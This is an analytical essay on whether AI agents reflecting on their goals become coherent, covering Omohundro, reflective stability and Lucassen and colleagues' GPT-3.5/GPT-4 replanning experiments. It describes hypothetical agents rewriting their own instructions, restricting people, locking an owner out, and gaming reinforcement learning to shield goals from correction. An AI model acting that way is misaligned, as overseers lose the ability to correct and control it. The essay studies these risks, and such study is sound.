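*Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* objects that Omohundro's argument assumes an AI that is already fairly rational, and it isn't clear that every AI will be. Today's language models often miss errors in their own text, and they contradict themselves most when related questions are asked separately. An agent with these weaknesses may repeatedly suffer losses from a conflict between its goals without recognizing that the losses have the same cause.

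Looking for conflicts also takes effort. To be certain that its preferences among 100 options contain no cycle, an agent has to compare all 4,950 pairs, and with 1,000 options there are 499,500. An agent that has lost $30 once has little reason to do so much work. Checking only the few choices it makes often would be more sensible, and would leave it coherent in those but possibly incoherent elsewhere. Omohundro's condition about resources allows for this but makes his conclusion much weaker.

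The agent must then be able to make the repair. Omohundro thinks a powerful system would treat any barrier to changing itself as a problem to solve, for example by building another agent to do what it cannot. *Preference stability* points out that less advanced agents might not understand which changes to themselves lead to which outcomes. Such an agent would want to improve itself without disturbing its preferences, but would not know how.

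A language-model agent can usually edit its notes and sometimes its instructions, but not the weights that produce most of its preferences. A note to stop offering discounts competes with those preferences every time a customer asks for one. An agent can therefore decide to become coherent and still fail, as Claudius may have done. If it resolves the conflict badly and records the result, the mistake can stay in its notes as long as any other false lesson.

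### The agent is its own judge

An agent that can rewrite itself freely still has to use its present preferences to decide what to become. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that this is why an AI with flawed goals would not repair them in the way its developers hoped. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but people who understand this and reflect on their lives still prefer to love a few children rather than spend all their time at sperm and egg donor clinics.

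The page distinguishes mistakes about facts from unwanted goals. If an AI keeps mispredicting biology experiments, it has a reason to fix the fault, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. If it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will conclude on reflection that wanting them leads to more of them, so it will see nothing wrong with the goal. A developer who sees an AI correct its factual errors therefore can't assume that it will correct its goals too.

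Small differences in agents' starting goals can also lead to very different results. Suppose two shopkeeping agents both want to obey the owner and to be honest with customers, and the owner asks for a misleading advertisement. One agent cares slightly more about obedience, so it decides that honesty was only ever a means to good business and drops it as a separate goal. The other cares slightly more about honesty and decides to obey only honest instructions. Both have removed the conflict, and each approves of its new goals.

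Yudkowsky (2016) describes the general case in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. An AI could have any of several properties and would want to keep whichever one it had. Reflection alone will not lead all such AIs to the same property.

This objection leaves the prediction of coherence standing. It removes the hope that reflection would also make the goals the intended ones.

### Reflective stability

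A property of an agent is reflectively stable if the agent would choose only designs that keep the property when redesigning itself or building a successor. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that values only paperclips. It would build only agents that value paperclips, because any other kind would make fewer paperclips.

He contrasts this with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option it expects to be good enough. Suppose an agent running a shop only wants to make at least $1,000 a week. It would approve a successor with the same aim, but it would also approve one that made as much money as possible, since that one should easily pass $1,000. The original aim carries over only if the agent happens to choose the first successor, so an owner who picked the agent because it wasn't greedy might end up with a greedy one.

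Stability is therefore desirable only if the property itself is desirable. The owner would want the agent's honesty to be reflectively stable, but not a fondness for paperclips.

Researchers have found it hard to combine stability with a willingness to be corrected. Lucassen and colleagues cite early theoretical work in which researchers searched unsuccessfully for a utility function that would make an agent pursue an outside goal, remain indifferent to being shut down, and keep both traits if it could modify itself. Common training methods aren't designed to produce reflective stability, yet they have made current models fairly well behaved. Lucassen and colleagues wanted to know how long this good behavior could last.

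### How good replanning could unsettle a goal

They describe an agent's aims as a planning stack, with the most general aim at the top and the current action at the bottom. A shopkeeping agent might have this one:

1. Do what the owner wants.
2. Make the shop profitable.
3. Attract more customers.
4. Offer discount codes.
5. Write an email announcing the codes.

Suppose the agent learns that nearly all the shop's customers already get a staff discount. If it replanned from the third item, it would choose something else, such as longer opening hours, so it should abandon the codes and the email. If it learned only that the shop had a new email program, replanning from any level would still lead it to write the email, so reconsidering would waste time.

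Lucassen and colleagues call this test the counterfactual priority change criterion. An agent should step back from its current action if replanning from any item on the stack, with everything it now knows, would lead to a different action. If it steps back sooner, it spends time working out the same plan again, and if it steps back later, it spends time on a plan it will abandon.

Applying the criterion to the whole stack is dangerous. Suppose the agent does what the owner wants only out of habit, and would rather please the customers if it thought about it. Examining the first item would then change what the agent does next, so a perfect replanner would examine it. The agent had behaved well only because it left that aim unexamined, so the skill that makes it good at long tasks would also make it disloyal.

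Lucassen and colleagues don't expect real agents to replan from every level before each action, which would be slow and take a lot of computation, but they expect more capable agents to come closer to doing so. The danger requires an agent that both reexamines its highest aims when it replans and would not endorse them on examination. An agent with such aims may keep them for years if nothing prompts it to examine them.

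In the outlined procedure, every new plan starts from at least the first item on the stack, so the agent never replaces that item. An agent built this way would question the owner's wishes only if it regarded them as a means to something else.

### When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed strategy

Lucassen and colleagues tested whether models already replan in this way by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 quadratic equations to solve. They told the models to start by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. None of the equations could be factored neatly, so a model had to abandon factoring to succeed.

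The researchers cut each solution into short pieces and used GPT-4 to find where the model had changed methods. This worked 98.5% of the time on artificial examples where they knew the answer. They also interrupted the model at intervals and asked whether it should switch, having it answer either after reasoning or in a single word. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would say yes at the moment it switched and at no other time.

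GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes shortly before it switched. GPT-3.5 showed no such pattern, and its reasoning about whether to switch contained many mistakes. Lucassen and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable models come closer to meeting the criterion.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is thin. They tested two models on one kind of problem and had no numerical measure of how closely a model followed the criterion. Different wordings of the question about switching gave substantially different results, and since all of them passed the researchers' checks, they picked one arbitrarily. The instructions also named the second method in advance. A model that moves from factoring to the formula has therefore shown that it can use a backup plan, but not that it can ask why it should solve the equation.

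In a second experiment, models repeatedly chose among three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. When told to use their own judgment, some kept pulling the first lever because its payout seemed high, until the researchers reminded them to try the others. GPT-3.5 did worst, the three versions of GPT-4 had no clear order, and none of the models reliably settled on the best lever. Models that failed to look for a better lever were far from the relentless replanning in the argument. But these models are now old, and reasoning models revise their methods far more readily.

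Lucassen and colleagues also offer two interpretations of their finding that GPT-4 had fewer preference cycles than GPT-3.5. Models may be approaching a stable set of preferences that still lets people correct them, although theorists have yet to describe one. Or they may be losing the inconsistencies that make correction possible, but will become harder to correct only when few are left. Both interpretations are consistent with GPT-4 being no harder to correct than GPT-3.5.

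### Why a language-model agent might question its instructions

Developers train agents to ask what each subtask is for. An agent that has finished sorting product reviews has to remember that it was sorting them to judge a product, and that it was judging the product because a user asked. It could then give the user the result, but it could also ask why it does what users ask, since the request reached it as text, much as its own subgoals did.

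An agent normally has no reason to replace its highest goal. If it wants to fetch coffee, deciding to want something else won't help it get the coffee. But it has a reason to find out what its highest goal is, and a language model's highest goal is unclear. The model's goals are implicit in billions of weights, shaped by human writing, training to be helpful and harmless, and practice at solving problems. Several different goals would explain the same good behaviour.

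An agent that examined its goals might conclude that it should be helpful in the way its developers intended. It might also decide that "following instructions" just means acting on whatever text came before, in which case it could write the instructions itself. Or it might prioritize preventing harm and infer that it should restrict people for their own safety. The agent could reach any of these conclusions by interpreting its training, without openly rejecting it. If it also reasoned about what it would do in charge of a whole company, or of the world, it would be considering situations far from any in which its developers had tested it.

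Such conclusions matter more when an agent has memory. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a strange conclusion about its goals in any given session. If it forgets each session when it ends, the conclusion affects only that session. But if all sessions share a memory, there is a 63% chance that the memory will contain at least one such conclusion after 10,000 sessions, and every later session can read it.

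An agent's behaviour can change without it revising any of its goals. If it comes to believe that other AI agents count as people, a rule to be honest and helpful to people will apply to them too. A check that looked only for changes to the agent's stated goals would miss this.

An agent could also use its memory to keep its goals stable, for example by recording them with an instruction that later sessions not reinterpret them. But before fixing its goals permanently, it would have reason to check that they were the right ones, and that could start the examination its developers hoped to avoid.

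One reply to this case is that training on long tasks discourages agents from changing their goals, because an agent that drifts from its task fails it and loses the reward. But this pressure fades once the behaviour becomes rare in training, so it may be too weak for situations that training didn't include. Developers can also have a second model review an agent's plans and any changes to its memory before they take effect. This review would have caught the note about writing its own instructions, if the agent had recorded its reasoning honestly and the developer had been willing to pay for the checks.

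Another reply is that a model with decent values will probably choose decent goals when it reflects, as most people do. But people have lasting social emotions that influence them while they reconsider their values, and nobody has shown that a language model has anything as durable.

The case shows that an agent could talk itself into an unintended goal, but it only lists possible bad conclusions and doesn't estimate how likely they are. Current models seldom notice conflicts in their own work without help, so most of them probably don't examine their goals deeply enough yet to reach such conclusions. That protection will weaken as developers train agents to review their work more thoroughly.

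### Which motives would survive

If an agent's motives conflict, reflection may favour some kinds over others. On one view, goals about results will prevail over rules about conduct. An agent that wants customers to be well informed has a reason to build successors that want the same, but one that objects only to telling lies itself does not, since it could hire an advertising agency that lies, or build a successor without the scruple, and never break its own rule.

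Some human motives work like this. Someone disgusted by insects may be happy for another person to pick them up, and might gladly lose the disgust if it got in the way of something important.

People don't treat all their rules of conduct as obstacles. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one and doesn't search for technicalities that would permit a betrayal. A capable agent could pursue honesty in the same way, and it would then regard building a dishonest successor as a failure of its own honesty.

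A goal can also concern what happens before the final outcome without being a rule about the agent's own actions. Suppose an agent wants its owner to control the shop at the end of the year. It might lock the owner out, run the shop its own way and return the keys in December. If it wants the owner to control the shop throughout the year, it can't do that. It would also want any other shopkeeper, including its successor, to respect this second goal.

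The claim that goals about results always override rules is therefore too strong. A developer should probably worry most about rules that mention only the agent's own actions. The developer could test these by asking the agent to design or instruct another agent, then checking whether it includes the rules in its design or instructions.

### How a model could protect its goals during training

A model might also try to influence what it becomes during training. It could reason about how its answers would affect later versions of itself, and choose answers that protect a goal it believes its developers want.

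A model can't edit its weights directly, but reinforcement learning changes them according to what the model does. Under the method used to train DeepSeek-R1, for example, the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts earn the same reward. So a model that always gave the rewarded answer, even if it disagreed with that answer, could in principle keep its other tendencies largely unchanged.

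A model that did this would be protecting its goals, as Omohundro predicts, but not resolving a conflict between them, because it could protect one goal without comparing it with the others. Its good intentions would also depend on its belief about what the developers wanted. If that belief were wrong, the model would be defending the mistake against the training meant to correct it.

### Coherent goals and good goals

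Coherence is a relation among an agent's goals, so goals can be coherent without being worth achieving. *Revealed Rationality* notes that a model can satisfy the axioms of rationality while pursuing misaligned objectives, and that larger models with mostly coherent preferences sometimes had unappealing goals.

Becoming coherent can make an agent worse. Suppose a shopkeeping agent has conflicting goals of profit and honesty, and misleads one customer in five. It will mislead nobody if it resolves the conflict in favour of honesty, but if it chooses profit, it may mislead every customer it safely can, and do so consistently across runs. Hägele and colleagues suggested that future AI failures may look like industrial accidents because models err differently each time. An agent that had settled on profit would instead fail the same way every time, so its owner would see fewer odd results that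 might arouse suspicion.
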